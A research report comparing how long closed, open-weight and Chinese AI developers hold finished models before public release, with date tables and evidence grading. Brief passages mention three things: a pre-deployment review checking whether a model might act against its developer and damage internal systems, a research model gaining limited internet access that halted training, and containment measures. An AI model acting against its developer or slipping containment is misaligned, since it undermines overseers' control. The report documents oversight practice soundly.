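# How long AI developers hold finished models before release: closed, open-weight and Chinese developers compared

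## What a holding period is and how it can be measured

A holding period is the time between the end of an AI model's training and the first day the general public can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that sell access to their models over the internet, have held some finished models for months. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team have a reputation for releasing models soon after training, as did Meta when it offered its Llama models for download. During a hold, the developer can test and fix the model and use it for its own research, while outsiders can do little to check what the model can do. Observers commonly infer from a quick release that the company has little left unreleased, or that it has not tested the model much. Both inferences depend on dates that are hard to establish, partly because "the end of training" and "the first day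 of public use" can each refer to more than one event.

### From training run to public use

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, starts with pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so it is not yet the finished product. In post-training, developers refine it by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science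 problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems before, or without, public release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that it can last from a few weeks to the model's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside a laboratory, such as AI research or the upkeep of training infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Earlier writers required that only the developer have access. The wider definition suits readers concerned about what models do inside laboratories, but it can't be used to measure a holding period, because internal deployment in that sense continues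 after release.

Some models then go to selected outsiders, which is called limited partner access. Anthropic's product documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* describes two models with the same capabilities: Fable 5.1, which any customer can use, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers by invitation to participants in the Project Glasswing programme. The practice is fairly common. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the AI policy research centre GovAI, mentions several models that developers released only to select entities in the first five months of 2026. Partner access does not end a holding period, since the partners are not the general public.

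Developers release models to the public in two ways. With hosted access, people use the model through a chat website or a programming interface, while the model stays on machines that the developer or an approved partner controls. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone can copy, run and modify them. A model available only through hosted access is called closed. A model with downloadable weights is called open-weight, even if its training data and training code stay private.

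Releasing weights also fixes a date more firmly than opening hosted access, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Hosted access can lapse, as it did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and restored on 1 July, according to the chronology in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). A company can also swap the model behind an unchanged name, as Xiaomi did according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

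Whether a model is Chinese and whether it is open-weight are separate properties, though people often conflate them because so many of the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The American companies Meta and OpenAI have both published weights (OpenAI's are called gpt-oss), and Alibaba has sold hosted access to some Qwen versions without publishing their weights. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a table of models and their abilities, lists country and accessibility in separate columns. Comparisons of holding periods should also separate the two, because otherwise an effect of openness could be mistaken for an effect of nationality.

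### When the clock starts

Post-training makes it hard to say when training ends. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and Epoch AI stresses how much time and experimentation this takes on large new models. Developers can also start using a model before it is finished. Anthropic gave its staff several successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, so internal deployment overlapped with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to who can access the model, and has no separate stage for a finished one. A holding period could therefore start on at least three dates: the last day of pretraining, the first day of internal use, or the day of the last change to the weights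 before release. The third fits the definition best, but it is also the date that outsiders can least often establish, so this report states with every figure which event marks the start.

Counting from the end of pretraining can overstate the holding period, because it includes months of further work on the model. A company that invests heavily in post-training can then look as if it were holding back a finished product.

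### When the clock stops

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, usefully suggests that records of the public end of a holding period track four milestones for each model: its announcement, the opening of hosted access, the publication of weights, and "actor-specific deployment", the day a given kind of user can put the model to work. These can fall on the same day or far apart. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days before publishing the weights of its largest version. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

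The fourth milestone, usable deployment, should have its own entry because being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between release and access. It reports that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least eight high-end graphics chips, worth some $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with the model's numbers stored at reduced precision. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained on the larger model's outputs) could run on a personal computer. A cloud company may have a new open-weight model working within hours of publication, while a small hospital may have to wait for a smaller derivative or for someone else to host the model, so the hospital will reach the fourth milestone later.

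However, all four milestones fall at the public end of the timeline, and measuring a hold also requires at least one starting event. Commey's analysis begins with a laboratory that already has its model, so it does not require the date when training stopped.

The measured length of a hold depends heavily on which two dates are used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining an open-weight model called Larch on 1 March, gives its staff an early version on 20 April, and makes the last change to the weights on 20 June. It announces Larch and opens hosted access on 11 July, then posts the weights on 1 August. On 29 August, volunteers publish a compressed version that runs on an office workstation. The table gives the "hold" in days for each pair of dates.

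| Clock starts at | Hosted access (11 July) | Weights (1 August) | Usable on a workstation (29 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining (1 March) | 132 | 153 | 181 |
| First internal use (20 April) | 82 | 103 | 131 |
| Last change to weights (20 June) | 21 | 42 | 70 |

Larch's holding period is three weeks if counted from the final weights to the hosted launch, and five months if counted from the end of pretraining to the download. Both counts use correct dates. By the definition above, the first day of general public use is 11 July and the hold is 21 days, regardless of whether or when the weights are released. This also keeps the comparison with closed models fair, since they have no weights release date. For example, if the developer of an invented closed rival waited 30 days between the last change to the weights and the hosted launch, Larch's hold is shorter than the rival's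 when measured to hosted access, but longer when measured to the release of its weights.

Under the same definition, the earliest date counts when a model launches in some countries before others, as GovAI found with certain releases in the EU and the UK. A one-day difference between dates is often due to time zones, which matters when the whole hold lasts a week or two.

### What counts as evidence for a date

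Public release dates are easy to find, at least to the month, but the end of training is harder to date. Epoch AI's table has columns for a model's release and publication dates but none for the date training finished. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. The disclosures they list don't include the training date either, but they also suggest that developers publish test scores at every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. Outsiders could then date an unreleased model to within about a quarter of a year.

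Without any such rule, the quality of the evidence varies widely. The best evidence is a dated statement by the developer that names the event in question. Developers have recently published slightly more of these. In December 2026 Kaplan published charts of Anthropic's models over time. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 identified three unreleased internal models on the charts, dated August, September and November of that year. But a month on a chart can be treated as the start of a hold only if we know which event it marks. Anthropic had also not yet released any of the three models to the public, so only a minimum holding period could be calculated for each.

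The next source of dates is system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They are first-hand but tend to mention timing only in passing. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 snapshots, which comes from a system card, gives the order of events (snapshots, wider internal use, release) but no calendar dates. Summaries can be even less precise. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "September 2026", which leaves an uncertainty of up to a month, longer than the whole hold in the Larch example.

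Training logs, the records software writes during a run, can show to the minute when a computation ended. They rank lower mainly because each log covers only one run. An outsider also has to show that this run produced the released model and that no further training followed, and developers seldom publish enough to settle either point.

Bounds that outsiders compute from hardware are weaker evidence than the logs. If pretraining takes C arithmetic operations, and the developer has N chips that each manage r useful operations per second, the run lasts at least C/(N × r) seconds. For example, a run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each takes at least 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the chips came into service on 1 February, pretraining cannot have ended before the beginning of March. The inputs are usually estimates, and the bound applies only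 to pretraining. Outsiders' guesses from rumour, unnamed employees or the look of a benchmark chart are the weakest evidence, but they can suggest where to search.

### Why a knowledge cutoff is a poor substitute

The knowledge cutoff, available for many models, is roughly the date after which a model has no information about the world. The gap between this date and the model's release can be mistaken for the holding period. For example, if a model's knowledge stops in January and the public gets the model in June, the developer may appear to have held it for five months.

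"Cutoff" has more than one meaning. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, the latest date in the data, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that training used data up to July 2025. Measuring from the reliable cutoff instead of the training data cutoff therefore adds five months to the apparent holding period.

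Several models can also share a cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic released the first two in September and Haiku in October, each after what it calls "substantial post-training". The cutoff would be the same whether Anthropic finished all three together and held Haiku longest, or finished Haiku last.

Declared cutoffs are not very reliable either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events, about seven for every week since 2021, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, consistent with the declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the paper lists a declared cutoff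 of July 2024, but the drop came in September 2023 and the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, which may correspond to separate phases of training. The training data partly explains such mismatches. *Dated Data* (2024) traces them to imperfect removal of duplicates and to web archives in which much of the text is older than the archive's own date.

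A training data cutoff can only set an upper limit on the holding period, which runs from the end of training to the first day of public use. Training cannot end before the latest of its data exists, so the holding period can be no longer than the time between the cutoff and release. Fable 5.1 has a training data cutoff of June 2026 and was released on 1 September, so it was held for three months at most, though the true figure could be a few days. The limit is most reliable for open-weight models, because published weights don't change, whereas a developer can keep training a hosted model after launch.

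Internal use can show the minimum length of the hold. If staff were already using the finished model on some date F, then training had ended by F and the hold lasted at least P − F. This minimum is valid only if the staff had the final weights. If they had snapshots, like those Anthropic handed out for Opus 4.6, F can fall before E, and P − F may then overstate the hold.

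## How long closed laboratories hold finished models

OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it in March 2023, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is the longest hold in the table below, and the later ones are between six weeks and five months. However, hardly any of the later figures measure the time from the end of training to the public release of the same model.

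| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of training, about 8 August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | 218 | Fair: OpenAI fine-tuned the model further after the start date |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Training, between January and April 2024 | Public release, 20 June 2024 | 52 to 143 | Fair: a chief executive's remark, rounded to months |
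| o3 (OpenAI) | Preview, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 | Weak: exact dates, but two different versions |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | End of pretraining, early January 2025 | Public release, 17 February 2025 | About 45 | Fair: the count includes post-training |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First staff use of an early version, 24 February 2026 | Access for partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 | Exact dates, but no public release |
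| Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | First staff use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 | Exact dates, but two different models |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Latest training data, June 2026 | Public release, 1 September 2026 | At most 92 | Upper limit only |

### GPT-4's 218 days

Counting back 218 days from the release gives 8 August 2022, but OpenAI was still changing GPT-4 after that. Its system card compares an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the launched version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI must therefore have finished the launched version less than 218 days before its release in March. The exact figure depends on when the further training stopped.

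This is consistent with Pistillo's report that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before launch. Internal access would then have begun in mid-September, about five weeks after training supposedly ended, so staff apparently did not get the model as soon as the main run stopped. On the strict definition, 218 days is best read as an upper limit on GPT-4's hold.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Grok 3

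The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a passing remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) dates the essay to 29 January 2025 and works out that training took place roughly between January and April 2024. Anthropic released the model on 20 June 2024, 143 days after the earliest date in Amodei's range and 52 days after the latest.

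Amodei's remark can be read two ways. If he meant that training ended at some point in the window, the hold was between 52 and 143 days. If he meant that training took up the whole window, it ended in late April and the hold was about 52 days, give or take a couple of weeks because of rounding to months. The second reading seems more natural, since Amodei presumably knew the dates.

Willison notes that when users ask Sonnet for its training cutoff, the answer is April 2024, which favours a shorter hold. The LLMLagBench tests found that models are often wrong about their own cutoffs, but if this answer is right, training ended no earlier than April 1 and the hold was at most 80 days. Amodei mentioned the training date to support his argument that DeepSeek's V3 model, trained in November and December 2024, came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. An early date for Sonnet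 helps that argument, which is another reason to distrust the long end of the range. A hold of seven to twelve weeks looks like the safest estimate.

OpenAI presented test results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024 and released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test had supplied one of the December results, reported after the release that OpenAI had confirmed the public o3 was not the model the foundation had tested. The 117 days therefore include whatever work turned the tested version into the released one. They are not a minimum holding time for the released weights, which OpenAI may have held only briefly.

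A closed developer can move quickly, as xAI did with Grok 3. Elon Musk, who runs the company, announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February. The remaining post-training took up part of those roughly 45 days, so xAI held the finished model for less time than that.

### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the 114-day figure

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of the group, although it does not end in a public release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of very strong abilities during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The review examined whether the model might act against its developer's intentions and damage internal systems. Staff got "the first early version" on 24 February 2026. On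 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic gave a small set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work and announced that it would not make the model generally available.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision not to release the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it commits to safeguards for dangerous abilities. Its own rules would have allowed a release.

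Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Mythos Preview was an earlier model, so the June launch did not end its hold, which has no end date.

This undermines the second SemiAnalysis figure. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay before Fable at 114 days, assuming that "Mythos" finished training in mid-February (114 days before 9 June is 15 February). They are counting from the end of one model's training to the release of another. If Anthropic finished training Fable 5 in mid-May, Fable 5's own hold would be under four weeks, Mythos Preview's would still be open-ended, and 114 days would not be the correct figure for either model.

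The start date is also doubtful. Staff received an early version on 24 February, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the April system card on what it calls the final snapshot. Training almost certainly continued past mid-February, so even the wait from finished weights to partner access was probably shorter than 42 days.

Cloutier and colleagues offer mid-February as a concession for the sake of argument, not as a finding. They claim that open models now catch up faster, and they are answering the objection that closed laboratories may simply spend longer on safety testing than they used to, which would give open developers more time. They reply that even a generous guess at the recent delay is about half of GPT-4's. An upper estimate is good enough for that argument, and is misleading only when someone quotes it as the time Anthropic held a finished model.

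The dates are better suited to measuring how long the public waited for Mythos-like abilities after Anthropic's staff first had them. From first staff use to the release of Fable 5, that wait was 105 days, with one large exception. The public was still waiting after June for the cybersecurity ability that had kept Mythos Preview off the market, because when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 consequently performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

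### Recent models with half a timeline

Developers have disclosed internal use of several newer models, but not enough dates to measure how long they held them. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as having used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deploying it, and notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a "pre-final version". Both phrases describe models that were still changing. They suggest that developers regularly let staff try a model while training continues, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Staff can then find many of the model's faults before training ends, which leaves less work for the hold. A model released after a short hold may therefore already have had months of staff use.

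OpenAI's Astra is another partial case. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described Astra as an upcoming model that might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company decided that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI therefore had a testable version of Astra for at least those 14 days, but the dates show little about how long it held the finished model.

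The training data cutoff for Fable 5.1 shows only that its developer could have held the finished model for at most 92 days, as listed in the table. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same cutoff and came out in September, so the limit for them is 121 days, assuming a release on the last day of the month.

### Rules that build in waiting

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted rules that delay their models. These rules apply at different stages of development, though news reports tend to call them all pauses. Only a rule that delays the release of a finished model lengthens the holding period, because postponing or interrupting training delays completion and release by the same amount.

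OpenAI's November policy contains the first kind, requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Such a review need not take long. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview before staff use took one day. But a bad result in either of OpenAI's reviews keeps the model at its current stage.

Most of OpenAI's other measures from the same months apply to training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. After a research model then gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its *Securing our frontier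 model training environment*, from late October, describes the stronger containment under which training resumed. It also says that models in this research setting may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so their time there does not count as holding time. The September stoppage is a partial exception because it also covered evaluation, which could have delayed a finished model due for tests by up to 11 days.

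Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he would like legislators to adopt. Three of them involve waiting, and they affect the holding period in quite different ways.

Anthropic's most publicized measure was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei denied that any particular incident prompted the delay. This postpones a model that does not exist yet, and outsiders cannot easily verify that it is a sacrifice. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished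 pretraining a batch of models and be moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Neither had evidence to settle the question.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures can keep pace with development. The pause has no end date and will last until the company's filters against misuse are good enough. Anthropic will therefore hold any frontier model it finishes during the pause from general release for an unknown length of time.

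The oldest of the three unreleased models in Kaplan's December charts dates from August 2026. If its training ended that month, Anthropic had held the model for at least 95 days by 4 December. Most of that wait came before Amodei announced the pause, so the pause cannot fully explain it.

Anthropic's third measure is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The wait restricts only one use of the model inside the company, so a developer could obey the rule and still release the model on the day training ended. It does reduce one advantage of holding a model, because for two weeks the developer cannot use its private lead to build the next one.

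Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to estimate how much these waits would delay AI progress, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's 14-day rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The longer wait has less effect because research continues during it. These numbers depend on a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but it is plausible that the shorter wait has the larger effect, which suggests that a pause's length is a poor guide to how much it slows progress.

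### Whether holds have shortened since 2023

Closed laboratories were probably holding finished models for less time by the middle of 2026, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4, at 218 days, and Grok 3, at about 45, because both counts seem to start near the end of pretraining. The difference is large, but the two companies have different attitudes to risk. OpenAI's only later figure in the table is 117 days for o3, which spans two versions of the model. Anthropic's figures, seven to twelve weeks for Sonnet and at most thirteen for Fable 5.1, are compatible with no change.

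Indirect evidence suggests that holds are getting shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, did not dispute this in the remark the article quotes, and said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". Testing takes up part of any hold, so faster testing could shorten it.

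Cloutier and colleagues also found that releases of leading closed models have sped up. The average interval was 213 days in the period they call early scaling (2022 to 2024) and 120 days in the reasoning period that followed. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic between them have released a model every 51 days. It would be a mistake to read this as a fall in holding periods. A bakery can sell a loaf every minute even if each loaf cools for an hour, as long as it keeps sixty loaves on the rack. The same arithmetic applies here:

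average number of finished models waiting = average holding period ÷ average interval between releases

With a hold of 218 days and a release every 213 days, about one finished model is waiting at any time. With a hold of 114 days and a release every 51 days, about 2.2 are waiting across two companies, which is plausible. Holds of 218 days at the recent pace would mean more than four finished frontier models waiting at once. That would be a lot for two close competitors to leave unsold, so the faster pace is evidence against routine holds as long as GPT-4's, but not against holds of three or four months.

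A possible increase in reinforcement learning also complicates comparisons between 2023 and 2026. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that all of them were racing to scale it up to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. If that happened, a count that starts at the end of pretraining now includes much more training than it did for GPT-4. The time that developers hold finished models could therefore have fallen by more than such counts suggest.

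The choice of cases also skews the record toward long holds. People established dates for GPT-4 because it was a landmark, for o3 because OpenAI advertised it early, and for Mythos Preview because Anthropic refused to sell it. Routine upgrades attract no such attention. Suppose a company releases ten models, holding eight of them for 20 days each and two for 200. The median hold is 20 days and the mean is 56. But the two slow models account for 400 of the 560 days that models spend waiting, so an outsider who hears about a waiting model on a random day has a five in seven chance of hearing about a slow one. A record based only on well-known delays would put this company's typical hold at 200 days.

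A second bias works in the opposite direction. A model that the developer never releases has no end date, so any average of completed holds leaves out the longest ones. Mythos Preview is one example, and Anthropic's pause on general release may produce more. The record also has no data on the Gemini models from Google, the third large closed developer, and covers only one model from xAI. The record supports a range of weeks to a few months for ordinary closed models between 2024 and mid-2026, with much longer holds for the few that alarmed their developers.

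## How long open-weight and Chinese developers hold finished models

DeepSeek probably held its V3 model for less than four weeks before releasing it on 26 December 2024, and perhaps for only a few days. Of the open-weight models in the table below, V3 has the hold that is easiest to bound. For DeepSeek's later V4 and for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the known dates show when outsiders first used the models, but not when training stopped.

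DeepSeek's reputation for releasing models quickly rests partly on impressions. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, the analyst Dylan Patel contrasted the company with the more cautious Anthropic, saying, "For DeepSeek, they're like, 'Ship,' right?" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). The dates support him for V3 and R1, but much less for V4.

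| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | End of training, no earlier than 1 December 2024 | Public release, 26 December 2024 | At most 25 | Fair: a rival's remark, rounded to months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | End of training, no earlier than about 12 December 2024 | Public release, 20 January 2025 | At most about 38 | Weak: depends on the date for V3 |
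| DeepSeek-V4 preview | Chipmakers already had a version, 25 February 2026 | Public release, 24 April 2026 | 58 | Weak: the early version may have been unfinished |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, official version | Some users already had trial access, 19 July 2026 | Public release, 13 August 2026 | 25 | Weak, for the same reason |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Hosted launch, 16 July 2026 | Release of weights, 27 July 2026 | 11 | Good dates, but the hold ended on 16 July |

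### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to work out how long training took. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for each stage of training, where one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour. It also gives the size of the cluster, 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. If every chip was working on the model, then

training time = GPU-hours ÷ number of chips

| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 chips |
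|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days |

The pretraining figure agrees with DeepSeek's statement that each trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 3.7 days, which comes to about 55 days for the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 trained on. The totals leave out earlier research and trial runs, but only the final run matters for the hold. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to go back to an earlier state of the model, so repeated work probably added little time.

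The post-training figure understates the calendar time. A job that small seldom needs 2,048 chips, and on 64 of them it would take more than three days. People also have to prepare the examples and check the results, so the whole process probably took somewhat longer than 57 days.

This gives the length of the run but not the date it ended. The best available evidence for the end date is Amodei's remark that DeepSeek trained the model in "November/December". That can't be literally true, because the run took almost 57 days and V3 was released on 26 December, only 55 days after 1 November. Even if DeepSeek released V3 the moment training finished, the run must have started by about 30 October.

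If the remark means that training ended in December, it still implies that DeepSeek held V3 for at most 25 days. But a 25-day hold would put the training run between about 5 October and 1 December, which most people would describe as October and November. With a two-week hold, training would have lasted from about 16 October to 12 December. Shorter holds fit Amodei's description better, so a hold of under two weeks seems most likely.

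This estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. First, Amodei doesn't explain how he knew when DeepSeek trained V3, and he describes his account of its models as his best understanding from the outside. He may have used the figures in DeepSeek's report to count back two months from the release date. If so, he assumed there was almost no hold, and his dates aren't evidence that there was none. Second, his argument that DeepSeek lagged behind American developers gives him a reason to date V3 late.

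The case for a very short hold depends on Amodei's remark, because the limit without it is much looser. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so the hold was at most 178 days. If DeepSeek collected all its data before starting the run, subtracting the 57 days of training lowers the limit to 121 days. That rules out a hold as long as GPT-4's 218 days, but not one of three or four months.

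### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, which it trained to reason at length before answering, 25 days after V3. R1 uses the same base model as V3, and DeepSeek's description of R1's development narrows down when training could have ended.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. It collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and used V3 to make them more readable. Human annotators helped rewrite the reasoning in a more conversational style and checked the results. DeepSeek then began training R1 on these examples. For a later stage, it gathered about 800,000 more, using V3 to judge some of the answers and write some of the non-reasoning material. R1 therefore can't have been finished until the base model and a working version of V3 both existed.

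The two main runs each used 512 H800 chips and took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. R1's training began with R1-Zero's solutions, so the runs had to happen one after the other and took at least 278 hours, or 11.6 days, in total. If the base model was ready on 1 December, the earliest date allowed by the reading of Amodei above, R1 was finished no earlier than about 12 December and DeepSeek held it for at most 38 days. If the base model was ready on 20 December, the maximum is about 19 days. The annotators' work would shorten the hold further, but DeepSeek does not say how long it took.

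DeepSeek says that V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, although R1's own training examples came partly from V3. V3 most likely learned from an earlier model in the series. DeepSeek had released one, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024. V3's training is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek was already holding the finished R1 when V3 came out.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared with Patel on the Lex Fridman Podcast, reached a similar conclusion. He said outsiders don't know the exact timeline, but he thought DeepSeek was finishing R1's training around when it released V3 or soon after. If training ended after V3's release, DeepSeek held R1 for less than 25 days. It probably spent some of that time on evaluation, since it tested R1 on programming problems collected up to January 2025.

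### DeepSeek-V4 took longer

V4's release was slower. On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* reported that DeepSeek had already given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access, giving them a head start of several weeks over American competitors. People had expected the model around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April, 58 days after the Reuters report.

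Those 58 days may not be a hold, because DeepSeek could have trained V4 for several more weeks after Huawei received its copy. The newsletter article *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* described the model as still "in the final stages of development" and the shared copy as a prerelease version. The dates for Claude Mythos Preview have the same problem.

The early access shows that a hold can include a good deal of engineering unrelated to safety testing. Reuters notes that developers usually share new models with chipmakers so that the software runs efficiently on widely used hardware. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because users run them on many kinds of machine that the developer doesn't control. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Reuters that AI coding tools were cutting this optimization work "from months to weeks".

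DeepSeek's own documents add little about the start date. In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2026) says that V4 was already "driving our in-house agentic coding", meaning that staff were using it for programming tasks, but doesn't say when this began. The V4 model card from DeepSeek (2026) gives 24 April as the release date but contains no training dates. It also lists its own publication date as 27 April and an update on 24 April, three days earlier.

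The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more complicated end to training than V3's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. V4 was finished only after this last step. But DeepSeek could have been using a strong coding specialist internally before then, so staff use of "V4" might have begun with a model that DeepSeek never released.

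### Previews and official versions

The April release was a preview. On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the official V4 would follow in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It missed that date and released the smaller official model, V4-Flash, on 31 July, when Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版发布 智能体基准测试远超V4-Pro预览版* (2026) noted that the larger V4-Pro was not yet out. DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on 13 August, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

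These were new versions of the models. Caixin reported that the official V4-Flash scored far above the preview of the larger V4-Pro on tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). DeepSeek had evidently kept improving V4 after April.

Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek V4「满血版」曝光了！最快明天发布* reported on 19 July that DeepSeek was trying the official versions of both models on a limited group of users before the launch. One blogger suggested that users could recognise the new version because its reasoning began with "I'm" or "I'll" instead of "Let me". If the group had the final versions, DeepSeek held V4-Flash for at least 12 days and V4-Pro for at least 25. But DeepSeek may have trained the models further to fix problems found in the trial, in which case the holds were shorter.

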